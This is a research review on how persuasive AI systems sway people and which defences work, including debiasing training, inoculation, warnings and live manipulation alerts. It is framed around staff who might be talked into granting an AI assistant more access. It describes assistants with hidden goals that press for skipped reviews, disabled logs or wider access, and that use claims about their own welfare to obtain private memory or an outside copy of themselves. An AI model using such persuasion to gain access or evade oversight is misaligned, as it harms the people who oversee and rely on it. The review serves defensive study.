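| Human persuaders | Shift produced (points out of 100) | Further shift produced by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
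| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. This narrowed the gap but did not close it. No individual human was reliably better than the AI average. Among people who had started out against a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group of humans. The researchers attribute most of the AI's advantage to the number of factual claims it makes in a conversation.

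The fourth experiment measured charitable donations. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had raised money for years. A conversation with a canvasser raised the average donation by about 7p, compared with about 21p for a conversation with Claude Opus 4.6.

*AI Chatbots Are Better at Scamming People Than Human Scammers, Study Finds* (Prada, 2026) describes a simulated "pig-butchering" scam, in which the scammer befriends the victim before asking for money. Participants trusted the chatbot more than the human scammer and were more likely to do what it asked.

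### How far the results apply to work

Sceptics accept most of these results but question how far they apply outside the laboratory. The researchers paid people to talk to a stranger, for about 14 minutes in the policy experiments, and little depended on the outcome. People may also change their opinion without acting on it. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI can get people to sign petitions and give money, but that its effect on attitudes can be unrelated to its effect on actions.

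The effects also fade. When participants in the debater experiments were contacted again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, and neither the AI systems nor the humans had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that a superhuman persuader available to every political campaign and intelligence agency should have left visible traces by now, and finds none. In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, Linch (2026) also thinks that AI's advantage in the lab probably does not extend to the wider world, and adds that persuasive ability is much harder to measure than ability in mathematics or hacking. Simon expects several bottlenecks to limit AI persuasion. A persuader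 must first get people's attention, which is difficult, and changing a view they already hold is harder still.

An AI system must get people's attention before it can persuade them. This protects voters more than employees, who open the assistant every morning and ask for its advice. It is also less reassuring at work that persuasion fades. A voter has until election day to reconsider, but access that an engineer grants at the end of a conversation stays in place after the engineer is no longer convinced.

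Other features of their work should make employees harder to persuade than the participants were. A release manager is accountable for the release, can talk to colleagues, and knows more about software than most people know about national policy. But knowledge may help only a little. In the debater experiments, the AI systems' lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among people who knew more about the issue and 7.0 among people who knew less. None of these studies put an employee's job or an employer's systems at stake, so their figures can't be used to estimate the rate of bad approvals, but they do make it unwise to rely on staff to out-argue an AI system.

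### What to teach staff to do

Sabour and colleagues' results suggest starting with the request, since an assistant with a hidden goal did as much harm without a list of tactics as with one. The employee writes down the requested action in one sentence, such as "Release the new version without a second review", and leaves out the reasons. The employee can then ask what the action would change, who could undo it, and whether it would give the assistant more access or remove a check on the assistant. The answers determine how much care the decision needs, however good the argument is.

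The employee should then wait at least an hour before deciding, and spend that time away from the assistant, because nobody yet knows whether the effects of repeated conversations add up. The debater experiments give some indirect support for waiting. The AI systems normally replied in under a second with messages of about 294 words, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly human speed and length, it was no longer more persuasive than the coached debaters. But they changed speed and length together, and slowed the messages rather than the decision, so the result doesn't show how much an hour's wait would help.

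Some deadlines are real, so a company can decide in advance who may approve an emergency change and require that a human or a separate monitoring system confirm the emergency. An assistant's description of the crisis should not be enough to suspend the rule.

The employee then restates the assistant's case without the rhetoric. Suppose the assistant told a manager that she had carried the team all year, customers were waiting, everyone else had stopped doing second reviews, and the review had found nothing in the last thirty releases. Leaving out the praise, the pressure and the unsupported claim about everyone else, the manager would write, "The assistant proposes to skip the second review. Its reason is that the review found no faults in the last thirty releases." She should write this version herself, because an assistant that slanted the original could also slant the summary.

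Restating a weak case usually shows how little it contains. It helps much less against a one-sided argument, which has no rhetoric to remove and still omits the fact about the card details after it is restated. This is one reason for the last step, which is to take any decision about access or safeguards to a colleague who was not in the conversation and may remember the fault that the assistant left out.

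The colleague should read the short restatement first and form a view before hearing the employee's opinion. Sending the whole transcript would expose the colleague to the same persuasion, although a written argument tends to sway people less than a conversation does. The colleague also needs the authority to refuse the request, because by this point the employee may believe in it and argue for it well, and a colleague who can only comment may give way.

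The company should write a short list of decisions that require these steps, such as widening the assistant's access, switching off a log or a review, moving money, and sending confidential data outside the company. Writing the list in advance makes it harder for the assistant to argue that a particular request is too small to count. For other decisions, staff can follow good advice without these steps.

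These steps are inferences from the experiments, none of which taught them to anyone.

### Appeals to the AI's own welfare or rights

An assistant might tell an engineer that it finds each memory reset distressing and ask for a private store of notes that would survive the resets. This message combines a claim about welfare with a request for access, and staff should handle the two separately.

Researchers disagree about whether AI systems can have experiences or interests that matter morally. The Google DeepMind researchers whose work VentureBeat reported state that AI systems cannot have mental states or emotions, while other researchers consider the possibility serious enough to plan for. What an assistant says about itself does little to settle the question. Models learn from human writing, which is full of descriptions of distress, so a model could claim to be in distress whether or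 not it feels anything. Developers can also train a model to deny having feelings, so a denial is weak evidence too.

A course should therefore not teach staff that such a claim is manipulation by definition, or that a decent person would act on it at once. A sincere and correct claim could read exactly like a tactical one. The engineer doesn't have to decide which it is, and can instead record what the assistant wrote and what led up to it, then pass the record to whoever in the organisation is responsible for such questions.

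Even if the claim is true, that alone is not enough reason for the engineer to set up the private notes that evening. The notes might not relieve the distress, and the assistant could use them to keep plans or confidential data where nobody would see them. Considering the claim takes little effort and leaves every option open, but some things an assistant might ask for, such as a copy of itself on an outside server, may be impossible to reverse.

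A sympathetic employee could object that the company earns money from the system and so is a poor judge of whether it is wronging the system. That worry is reasonable, and the company can address it by sending such claims to a named person outside the product team, requiring a written answer with reasons, and letting the employee appeal. Someone who still thinks the company is wrong can object openly, ask to be taken off the work, or use whatever legal protection exists for whistleblowers. But secretly granting the system's request takes the decision away from everyone else, including people who might have agreed. An open review can also produce an arrangement that the employee could not safely make alone, such as notes that survive a reset but that staff can read.

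## Whether teaching cognitive biases and persuasion tactics makes people harder to sway

Dassanayake and colleagues expect lessons on cognitive biases to reduce the effect of persuasion, but such a lesson protects an employee only if several things happen in sequence.

For example, a release manager's AI assistant might argue for skipping the second review. She finds the reviews tedious and half believes they are pointless, and the assistant shows her thirty releases in which a review found nothing. She has taken a course that covered confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports an existing belief. To benefit from the course, she has to remember what the bias is, notice that it is affecting her now, and correct her judgement. She has to do this months later, without a reminder, while a deadline is close and the assistant is still arguing.

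Psychologists have tested the early steps many times and the later ones much less.

### Knowing about a bias and correcting for it

*Debiasing Decisions* (Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues, 2015) reports two of the best-known experiments on debiasing training, which aims to reduce cognitive biases. In each experiment, about 240 people went to a laboratory, where they took a test of three biases, were randomly assigned a training video or game, and then took a second version of the test. The half-hour video defined the biases, acted out examples and suggested ways to avoid them. The game, a detective story that took about an hour, led players into biased decisions, showed them how biased they had been, and gave them practice problems with feedback. Most participants later took a third version of the test online, after eight weeks in the first experiment and twelve weeks in the second.

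The table shows how much each bias fell, in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores vary. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

| Bias | Game, same day | Game, 8 or 12 weeks later | Video, same day | Video, 8 or 12 weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking oneself less biased than others | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Explaining behaviour by character and ignoring circumstances | 1.12 | 0.72 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
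| Confirmation bias | 1.09 | 0.58 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Relying too much on the first figure seen (anchoring) | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| Assuming that others think and feel as one does | 1.11 | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.14 |
| Judging likelihood by resemblance to a typical case | 1.51 | 1.05 | 1.80 | 1.09 |

These results are impressive for an hour's work, although the reduction in confirmation bias had roughly halved among game players after eight weeks. The anchoring row deserves little weight. Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet (2021), in *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions*, call that result meaningless because people's answers to the anchoring questions were too inconsistent with one another.

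The video was better than the game at teaching people to recognise biases in written examples. In the first experiment, scores on a 100-point test of this skill rose from 35 to 69 after the video and from 36 to 59 after the game. Yet the game players ended up less biased in their own answers, so a company that used such a test to choose between the two lessons would have picked the less effective one.

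The experiments had no untrained group, so some of the improvement may have come from taking similar tests repeatedly. Korteling and colleagues describe a later study by Rhodes and colleagues that checked for this by showing some people an unrelated video. The people who watched the video were also less biased eight weeks later, but the games reduced bias more.

Trials with control groups suggest a much smaller effect for a typical course. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases* (Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues, 2025) covers 54 randomised trials in educational settings, with 10,941 participants. In the 41 studies that measured whether people committed biases, training produced an average improvement of 0.26 standard deviations. If scores follow a normal curve, the average trained student would do better than about 60% of untrained students,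 compared with 50% if training had no effect. All the studies had an unclear or high risk of bias in their methods, and there were some signs that studies with disappointing results had gone unpublished. An ordinary lesson for employees will probably have an effect closer to this figure than to those in the table.

The biases that researchers have trained people to avoid also differ from the ones a persuasive assistant would exploit. Morewedge and colleagues chose theirs because they affect intelligence analysis. Korteling and colleagues list the tendency to copy other people's opinions as a well-known bias, but none of the 17 experiments in their review trained people to resist it. An assistant would exploit this tendency by falsely reporting that every other team has dropped a review.

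### Seeing the bias in oneself

People notice biases in others more readily than in themselves, a tendency called the bias blind spot. In *Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts*, Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues (2025) explain that people judge others by their behaviour but judge themselves by looking inward, where they can see their conclusion but not the process that produced it. The release manager can see that a colleague believes whatever suits him, but her own view of the reviews just seems right to her.

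Expertise does not remove the bias blind spot, the tendency to see oneself as less biased than other people. Heerma van Voss and colleagues tested 71 analysts who assess national risks such as floods and terrorism for a European government, along with 118 master's students, before and after a training session of about 40 minutes that combined a short lecture with a group exercise. Fifty-six analysts and 116 students completed both tests. The analysts showed less confirmation bias than the students, even on questions outside their field, but the two groups had similar blind spots. Training reduced confirmation bias by a similar amount in both groups. It also reduced the blind spot somewhat, but on average both groups still rated themselves less biased than other people.

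The size of a person's blind spot was unrelated to how biased they were, and the people who became more modest about their own judgement were not the ones whose judgement improved. These findings cast doubt on the idea that people must notice a bias in themselves before they can correct it. The training may instead have taught them a procedure, such as looking for evidence against a theory, that works even if they don't recognise their own bias. The result is only suggestive, because some of the tests were not very reliable, there was no untrained group, and the second test came straight after the training.

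People seem to resist persuasion better when they believe they can be fooled. In *Dispelling the Illusion of Invulnerability*, Sagarin, Cialdini, Rice and Serna (2002) taught students to distinguish adverts in which a real expert spoke on their own subject from adverts in which someone merely looked like an authority. After the lesson, students found the adverts with false authorities less persuasive and those with real experts more persuasive, so they had become more discerning as well as more resistant. In the third study, the lesson worked best when the researchers first showed participants that a false authority had just fooled them, and less well when they only told participants that they were vulnerable.

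*Drawing Participants Attention to Their Own Biases Reduces Formation of False Memories* describes a related experiment with 1,026 people who identified as Democrats or Republicans. Before showing everyone true and false news, the researchers gave some of them a demonstration meant to reveal their own political bias. Those people later reported fewer false memories of invented events than the others did, especially of events that suited their politics. The effect was somewhat stronger among people who had shown bias in the demonstration but also appeared among the rest, so exposing a person's bias may help without being essential. However, remembering a false story is different from being talked into a decision.

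On this evidence, a lesson on false claims of authority should begin with an exercise in which staff can fall for one. An engineer who has just accepted a request because "the head of security" supposedly approved it is less likely to think the lesson is meant for someone else.

### Using the lesson in a new setting, months later

Most debiasing experiments test people soon after training, on problems like the ones they practised. An employee will meet real manipulation in a different form, with nothing to connect it to the course. Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019), in *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, came closest to testing whether training helps in those conditions.

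They offered the detective game to graduate students at a French business school. The students also solved a business case in one of their ordinary classes, under different teachers, and nobody told them the two were connected. In the case, which is based on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, the student runs a racing team and must decide whether to race on a cold day. The story and the potential winnings favour racing. One graph shows engine failures at various temperatures and seems inconclusive by itself. Only a student who compares it with a second graph, of races without failures, will see that the engine is almost certain to fail in the cold.

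Among the 182 students who had already played the game, 58.8% made the wrong choice and raced, compared with 72.2% of the 108 who had not. The difference is 13.4 percentage points, or 19% of the untrained rate (13.4 / 72.2). The article gives the reduction as 29%, but the abstract of *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* on the Association for Psychological Science's website gives 19%, which fits the raw numbers. Korteling and colleagues treat the 19% as the share of students who benefited, but the raw numbers imply that about 13 in every 100 did.

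The researchers did not assign students to the groups at random. Students signed up for a session, and its date determined whether they trained before or after the case, so keener students might have trained earlier. To check for this, the researchers looked only at the 94 students who trained within three days before or after the case, and found a wider gap, 48.0% against 72.7%. The effect was also not significantly smaller for students who trained about six or seven weeks before the case than for those who trained up to 11 days before it, though only 57 students had trained that far ahead.

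The students' written reasons suggest how the training helped. Trained students gave fewer arguments for racing than untrained students did (an average of 1.45 compared with 2.07), but not significantly more arguments against it. The training apparently made them less inclined to argue for the tempting option. That may not protect people enough against an AI assistant, which can make the arguments for them. The students also had both graphs, while an assistant with a hidden goal could show only the first.

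Korteling and colleagues searched for every study that had measured the effects of debiasing training at least two weeks later or in a realistic new setting. They found twelve studies of the first kind, and only one of these, the racing case, also met their standard for a realistic new setting. They concluded that there was not enough evidence that such training substantially improves real-life decisions. They suspect that people learn a "trick" for a certain kind of problem without changing how they think in general. A trick would be good enough for an employer if staff used it on the right occasions, but a manipulative message seldom looks like the exercise in which they learned it.

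The evidence that training can last has improved since that review. *Critical Thinking Classes Can Reduce Common Biases* (Bishop, Feltz and Conway, 2026) compared 113 American undergraduates in a semester-long critical thinking class with 284 in other philosophy classes. The teacher introduced each rule with an easy case and got students to commit to the rule. One rule was that unrecoverable money or effort is not a reason to continue. Students then practised for the rest of the semester on mixed problems where it was harder to see that the rule applied.

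At the start and end of the semester, students rated how strong a reason a set of facts gave for a conclusion, from 1 (no reason) to 7 (very strong reason). For an argument based on unrecoverable costs, the trained group's average fell from 5.37 to 1.41, while the other group's stayed at about 5.5. The class had large effects on four of the five errors it covered. Students had done well from the start on the fifth, the belief that a run of luck must even out. Sixteen months later, the trained students still did better on new questions about the same four errors.

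However, only 28 trained students took that last test, and all the students had chosen their own classes. The later questions also had the same format as the earlier ones, so they tested memory for the rules more than the ability to apply them in an unfamiliar situation. And few employers will give their staff a semester of practice.

None of these experiments tested people under the pressure the release manager faces. Morewedge and colleagues' participants sat in private cubicles. The business students made a difficult decision, but nobody argued with them while they made it.

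### How inoculation works

Inoculation teaches people about the persuader's methods instead of their own biases. The psychologist William McGuire proposed it in 1961 by analogy with vaccination, in which a weakened germ prepares the body for a stronger one. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (Komissarov, 2026) describes its two parts: threat, which is the realisation that one's present view is open to attack, and refuting the attack in advance.

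For the release manager, an inoculation lesson might go as follows.

1. The trainer warns her that an AI assistant may try to talk her out of the second review, and that sensible people have given in to such attempts.
2. She reads a weak version of the attack, such as "Nobody bothers with second reviews any more."
3. The trainer explains what is wrong with it. The only source for the claim is the assistant, and other teams' releases may carry smaller risks.
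4. She answers a different version herself, such as "The best teams trust their release managers."

McGuire contrasted this with a supportive defence, which gives people more reasons for the view they already hold. A course that only explained why second reviews are valuable would be a supportive defence, giving the manager good reasons for the review but no practice in answering an attack on it.

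In a 2010 meta-analysis of inoculation experiments, Banas and Rains found that inoculation made people more resistant to persuasion than no treatment did, by about 0.43 standard deviations on average. It also worked better than supportive defences, and it helped against arguments the lesson had not covered, an effect researchers call umbrella protection. This matters in the workplace because a trainer can't predict every argument an AI assistant will make.

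Later researchers adapted the method to misinformation, usually under the name prebunking. They teach people to recognise techniques, such as emotional language or scapegoating, that appear in messages on many subjects. In the game *Bad News*, players produce misinformation. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) reports that playing it made people rate tweets that used common misinformation techniques as less reliable. In a large field experiment that Komissarov describes, researchers ran 90-second lessons as YouTube adverts, which reached about 5.4 million users at about five US cents per view. Viewers became better at identifying manipulative content in later tests.

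Short lessons can therefore improve recognition cheaply and on a large scale. It is less certain that people who recognise a technique will judge the message better or refuse to comply with it.

### Better judgement or more suspicion

A person who rates misleading tweets as less reliable may have learned to spot them or started to doubt all tweets. In *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News* (2023), Modirrousta-Galian and Higham reanalysed earlier studies of inoculation games and found that players had mainly become more likely to call any item false, including true ones.

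Comparing the shares of manipulative and honest messages that people reject doesn't fully establish whether a course has made them better at telling the two apart. Suppose an employee finds every message suspicious to some degree and rejects those above a certain threshold, and that manipulative messages seem more suspicious than honest ones by one standard deviation on average. With a high threshold, the employee might reject 16% of the manipulative messages and 2.3% of the honest ones. If a course only lowers the threshold, those shares could rise to 69% and 31%. The gap would grow from about 14 percentage points to 38, although the employee's ability to distinguish the two kinds hasn't changed.

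Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to separate ability from caution, avoids this problem. It measures ability as

d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where H is the share of manipulative messages that the person rejects and F is the share of honest ones. The function z converts each share into a distance from the middle of a normal curve, in standard deviations. Before the course, d′ is about −1 − (−2) = 1. Afterwards it is about 0.5 − (−0.5) = 1, so the employee's ability has not changed.

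A meta-analysis that applied signal detection to 33 inoculation experiments, with 37,075 participants, supports the more hopeful explanation. Poonsiriwong and colleagues report that it found inoculation improved discernment without making people distrustful in general. It should carry more weight than the earlier reanalysis because it draws on far more evidence and uses a method designed for this dispute. But the result is an average over many experiments, so a particular course could still make people distrustful in general, especially if it tells staff not to trust the AI system.

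Poonsiriwong and colleagues describe five studies, with 7,286 participants, of inoculation against emotional manipulation. The lesson made people better at identifying manipulative language, but it helped them tell true content from false only when the researchers also prompted them to think about accuracy. A likely reason is that emotional language is an unreliable sign of falsehood. A warning about a dangerous fault can sound alarming and still be true, while false reassurance can sound calm. Lessons on emotional tactics should therefore also remind staff to ask whether a claim is true.

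Bishop and colleagues included two sound arguments in the tests to check whether their class had made students too suspicious. At the end of the semester, the trained students' ratings of these arguments had barely changed. Sixteen months later, they rated one of them 5.57 out of 7 on average, compared with 6.27 in the other group. The researchers could not tell whether this difference reflected excessive doubt or a healthy reluctance to be certain. It was much smaller than the improvement on the faulty arguments, which suggests that long practice with specific rules need not make people cynical.

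### Puzzles and headlines compared with a conversation

Nearly all of this research uses judgement puzzles or fixed messages such as tweets and adverts. The puzzles have correct answers, and nobody has a stake in which answer a person gives. A fixed message stays the same after a reader recognises the tactic, but an AI assistant can respond to an employee's resistance by switching to another.

The assistant can also exploit the training. Suppose the release manager tells it that she is worried about confirmation bias. The assistant could praise her for being careful and offer her a weak case against skipping the review. She would then have considered the opposing view, as she was taught, and become more confident in the wrong decision.

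Another difference, according to Poonsiriwong and colleagues, is that manipulative replies in a conversation are mixed with helpful ones, and the person often has to act before the conversation ends. A participant who rates twenty tweets knows that some may be misleading, but the release manager is thinking about the release and may have had two hundred useful replies from the assistant before a manipulative one.

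Researchers have only recently begun to test inoculation against chatbots. Komissarov reports that students in courses on using AI became more discriminating after being misled by its mistakes, but these are informal classroom observations. Komissarov also notes that inoculation traditionally protects an opinion people already hold, whereas AI users need to decide how far to trust each new answer.

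That difference suggests where inoculation is most likely to help at work. Employees have no settled opinion about most of an assistant's suggestions, so inoculation has no existing view to protect. But a company can give staff a settled view on a few points, such as the rule that a colleague must approve any change to the assistant's access. Trainers could then inoculate staff against the arguments for making an exception. Employees would only have to recognise that the assistant was asking for an exception, without having to diagnose a bias or identify a tactic during the conversation.

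## Warnings, AI literacy lessons and live alerts tested against persuasive AI

Several experiments published in 2026 tested protective measures on people while they talked with a persuasive AI system. The results ranged from no detectable benefit to a 78% reduction in the AI's effect on people's beliefs, and some measures that seem similar had very different results.

### Why a warning might help

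Forewarning means telling people in advance that someone will try to influence them. Psychologists studied it long before chatbots existed. Wendy Wood and Jeffrey Quinn combined the earlier experiments in *Forewarned and forearmed?* (2003) and found that people who knew an appeal was coming generally resisted it more than those who did not. One likely reason is that a warning prompts people to think of objections.

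Persuasion knowledge theory, which Marian Friestad and Peter Wright set out in 1994, offers another reason. People learn over their lives how advertisers, salespeople and others try to influence them, and they read a message differently once they recognise it as such an attempt. A release manager who regards her assistant as a neutral adviser may accept the thirty clean reviews as fact, but if she suspects it is trying to get rid of the review, she may ask what it left out.

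The theory also predicts that a warning will be useless if it tells people only what they already know about the persuader, because it gives them no new reason to question the message.

### Warnings before a conversation

Orchinik and Rand (2026) tested a four-sentence warning in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*. They told people that AI models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, can be prompted to persuade or manipulate, and may present only one side of an issue.

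The two experiments had 3,208 American participants in total. Participants answered questions about their views on a political topic, read either the warning or nothing, and had at least three exchanges with an AI model that was trying to change their views. They then answered the same questions again. The first experiment used GPT-4.1 and covered housing policy, while the second used Grok 4.5 and covered fifteen topics.

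People who read the warning changed their views 48.1% less than those who did not (95% confidence interval 36.8% to 59.5%). This figure averages percentages calculated separately for each topic and style of argument, because the AI changed views much more in some cases than in others. The average reduction was only about 2 points on a 100-point scale. It was 1.8 points in the first experiment and a little over 3 in the second, where the effect of the general warning on its own narrowly missed statistical significance.

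The true percentage may be somewhat higher than 48.1%, because some of the change in the unwarned group was not persuasion and no warning could have prevented it. People who give an extreme answer tend to give a milder one the second time, and the AI nearly always argued against a participant's first answer, so this shift could look like persuasion.

In the second experiment, some participants were also told which side the AI would argue for. This made no significant difference, with a reduction of 3.5 points compared with 3.2 for the general warning alone. This is the most useful result for an employer, because a company can give the general warning without suspecting anything in particular, whereas it can't tell staff the aim of a system that has hidden it.

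The warning did not significantly reduce people's trust in generative AI, which fell by 0.8 points out of 100. That is reassuring, but it doesn't show that people became more discerning, because the study had no comparison group that talked with an honest, balanced AI.

This gap matters because most of what an office assistant writes is honest. Suppose an assistant gave 99 honest recommendations for each manipulative one, and the warning halved the influence of them all. The warning would be worthwhile only if the manipulative recommendation did more harm than the 99 honest ones did good.

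### Disclosing what the AI is trying to do

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, compared telling people that they were talking to an AI with telling them what the AI had been instructed to do. Each of 1,500 British adults had a short conversation with a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. One group saw no label, and a second saw a prominent notice that the chatbot was an AI. People in a third group saw the same notice, were told that the chatbot had instructions to change their opinion and to conceal this, and could read the instructions themselves.

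The chatbot moved people by 12.6 points with no label and by 13.1 points with only the AI notice, a negligible difference. It moved people who learned its purpose and instructions by 6.3 points. Persuasion knowledge theory predicts this pattern. In every group, including the one without a label, 98% or 99% of people knew that they had talked to an AI, so the notice gave them no new information. Those who learned the chatbot's purpose reported arguing with it more in their heads, but they were not significantly angrier.

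The researchers chose issues on which AI had already proved persuasive. They disclosed the chatbot's purpose, method and secrecy together, so the experiment can't show which of these mattered. The experiment also depended on a truthful account of the chatbot's instructions, which a dishonest operator would not provide. A system with an unintended goal might have no such instructions to disclose.

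### Labels and warnings that did little

Labels on written messages have been similarly ineffective. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed each of 1,601 Americans a message written by GPT-4o in favour of one of four policies. They told one group that an expert AI model had written the message, told another that a human policy expert had, and told the third nothing about who wrote it. The messages shifted people's views by 9.7 points on average, with no significant differences between the groups, although 94.6% of people who saw the AI label believed it. The messages were factual and the policies little known, so labels might matter more for emotional messages or familiar disputes.

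*Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes an earlier experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when the label named an AI as the author. But people who rate an argument poorly may still move towards its conclusion, so Gallegos and colleagues measured participants' views before and after they read the message.

A warning about the AI's purpose can also fail. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, had 2,012 American e-book readers choose a book from a large catalogue. The researchers randomly designated one in five of the books as sponsored. Of the people who used a search engine that put sponsored books near the top, 22.4% chose one, compared with 61.2% of those who used a chatbot instructed to promote them. When the researchers warned another group that the chatbot would promote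 some books, and marked these as "Sponsored", 55.5% still chose one.

The difference of 5.7 percentage points was not statistically significant. A benefit of that size may still be real, because the researchers had planned for groups of about 400, enough to detect a difference of around 10 points. They also tested the unwarned and warned groups about two weeks apart, which makes the comparison slightly less reliable. If the warning did help, its effect was small. Chance alone would have produced a rate of about 20%, so the chatbot raised the rate by 41.2 points without the warning and by 35.5 points with it, which is about 14% less.

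The chatbot's methods may explain why. Its success was most closely associated with describing the unsponsored books briefly and flatly or with discouraging caveats. A warned reader could discount the chatbot's praise for a sponsored book but could not know what it had left out about the others, and the researchers had asked participants not to look the books up. Some readers may also have knowingly accepted a promoted book, since sponsorship was random and the book was as likely to be good as any other.

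Warnings also failed against a writing assistant whose autocomplete suggestions favoured one side of a social issue. Williams-Ceci and colleagues (2026) tested it in two experiments with 2,582 people, according to beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues; Synthetic Sources?*. People who used the assistant moved towards its position. PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* reports that the researchers warned some people about the bias before they wrote and told others straight afterwards, but neither step reduced the shift.

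Unsung's *Their attitudes about the issues still shifted* adds that the researchers had modelled these messages on ones in real AI applications, and that even people who used none of the suggested text changed their attitudes. A writing assistant may be hard to see as a persuader because it doesn't openly argue. Most participants thought the assistant was balanced and had not influenced them. Many employees use AI to draft text as well as to answer questions, and a warning that works for a conversation may not protect them while they write.

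### A lesson in how language models are trained

A course can also teach people how AI systems come to produce persuasive or biased text. Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Train Yourself as an LLM*, tested a lesson of about 15 minutes in which people play the part of a language model in training. They predict the next word, learn to answer questions by imitating examples, and choose whichever of two answers earns the higher reward. They also see how a model can pick up stereotypes and use emotion or personal details to persuade. A control group watched an 11-minute video about the history of AI.

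Each of the 274 participants then chatted with one of three chatbots. The first asked for donations to Save the Children, and the second tried to get money for no particular cause. The third recommended hotels and prioritised some that it marked as "Featured". The researchers counted people as persuaded if they agreed to pay anything or chose the target hotel.

The lesson reduced the odds of persuasion by 42%, an odds ratio of 0.58 (p = 0.045). If half of an untrained group were persuaded, about 37% of a trained group would be. The result is fragile because the confidence interval runs from 0.34, a large benefit, to 0.99, almost none. Participants also knew they would not lose real money.

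It is unclear how the lesson worked. People who took it rated their own AI literacy higher, but people with higher ratings were not significantly harder to persuade. In the *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) experiment, 407 people used an assistant that argued against expert recommendations, and those who rated their AI literacy higher relied on the assistant more. An employer that judged a course by asking staff how well they now understood AI could therefore be misled.

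The lesson may also have made people resistant to persuasion of every kind. Trained people were less likely than untrained people to give in to each of the three chatbots, including the one raising money for charity, and Fan and colleagues acknowledge general resistance as a possible limitation. They see some evidence of discernment in the hotel scenario, where trained people rated the chatbot as more truthful than untrained people did. That rating is an odd measure of success, because the researchers' own analysis found that biased information was this chatbot's most common persuasive technique.

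### Alerts during the conversation

People do not need to remember a lesson if an alert appears at the moment of manipulation. Poonsiriwong and colleagues used a program called AI Watchdog to compare alerts with advance briefings. In the program, a cartoon dog beside the chat barks when a separate AI model detects a manipulative reply.

The study's 150 American participants used a chatbot to plan a trip to Paris and to research a work presentation. In ten of its 28 replies, the chatbot followed instructions to manipulate the user by flattering them, favouring a brand, claiming to have human memories or feelings, slipping in unrequested topics or giving harmful advice. Each of these replies led to a decision, and the researchers measured compliance as the share of decisions in which people did what the chatbot steered them to do.

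The researchers randomly assigned 30 people to each of five groups:

- The control group had no protection and complied 71.7% of the time.
- People who read a briefing on the five kinds of manipulation before they started complied 60.0% of the time.
- People who read the briefing and also wrote an example of a manipulative message complied 59.3% of the time.
- People who received alerts that they could dismiss complied 53.7% of the time.
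- People who had to write a reply to each alert before they could continue complied 63.0% of the time.

Only dismissible alerts produced a statistically significant reduction. Their effect was clearest when participants chose between two real Paris hotels, both of which they could look up. The chatbot praised the hotel that cost more and had lower Google ratings. Half of the control group chose it, compared with 13% of the people who received the dismissible alerts.

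Yet the alerts did not make people better at pointing out manipulation. Participants in every group could flag any reply they thought was manipulative, but 80% flagged none of the manipulative ones. People who received the dismissible alerts were no more likely than the control group to think afterwards that the chatbot had been manipulative. An employer that counted only reports of suspicious messages would have concluded that these alerts had failed.

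The compliance figures may also overstate the effect of the manipulation, because no group received the same suggestions without it. Some of the 71.7% may have been ordinary agreement with reasonable ideas. In the group with dismissible alerts, the program flagged about nine of the ten scripted manipulations but also about four of the other 18 replies, so nearly a third of its alerts were false alarms. The researchers did not report whether these led people to reject good suggestions. The decisions were also hypothetical, so participants did not face the consequences of a poor choice.

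### Alerts that reveal the AI's tactics and motives

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) tested a more detailed kind of alert. The 488 participants asked an AI adviser about a topic they felt unsure of, such as managing money. The adviser had a hidden harmful aim, for example to steer them towards high-risk financial decisions. Everyone sent it at least seven messages, and about half used DISARM, an interface the researchers had designed to protect them.

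After the adviser's third reply, a DISARM user had to read a notice that the chatbot might be manipulative. From then on, a small tag under each manipulative reply labelled the pressure as emotional, cognitive or social. The user could open the reply to see the manipulative words highlighted, with an explanation of the tactic and the hidden motive it might serve. The user could also see a summary of the whole conversation. The researchers had dropped an earlier, more detailed panel because people in a pilot study found it overwhelming and rarely used it.

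People moved an average of 15.3 points towards the harmful belief without DISARM and 3.3 points with it, a reduction of 78%. With DISARM, they also trusted the adviser's intentions much less. Their plans to follow its advice changed too, but less than their opinion of its ethics and reliability. In about 40% of their messages, they went along with the adviser without pushback.

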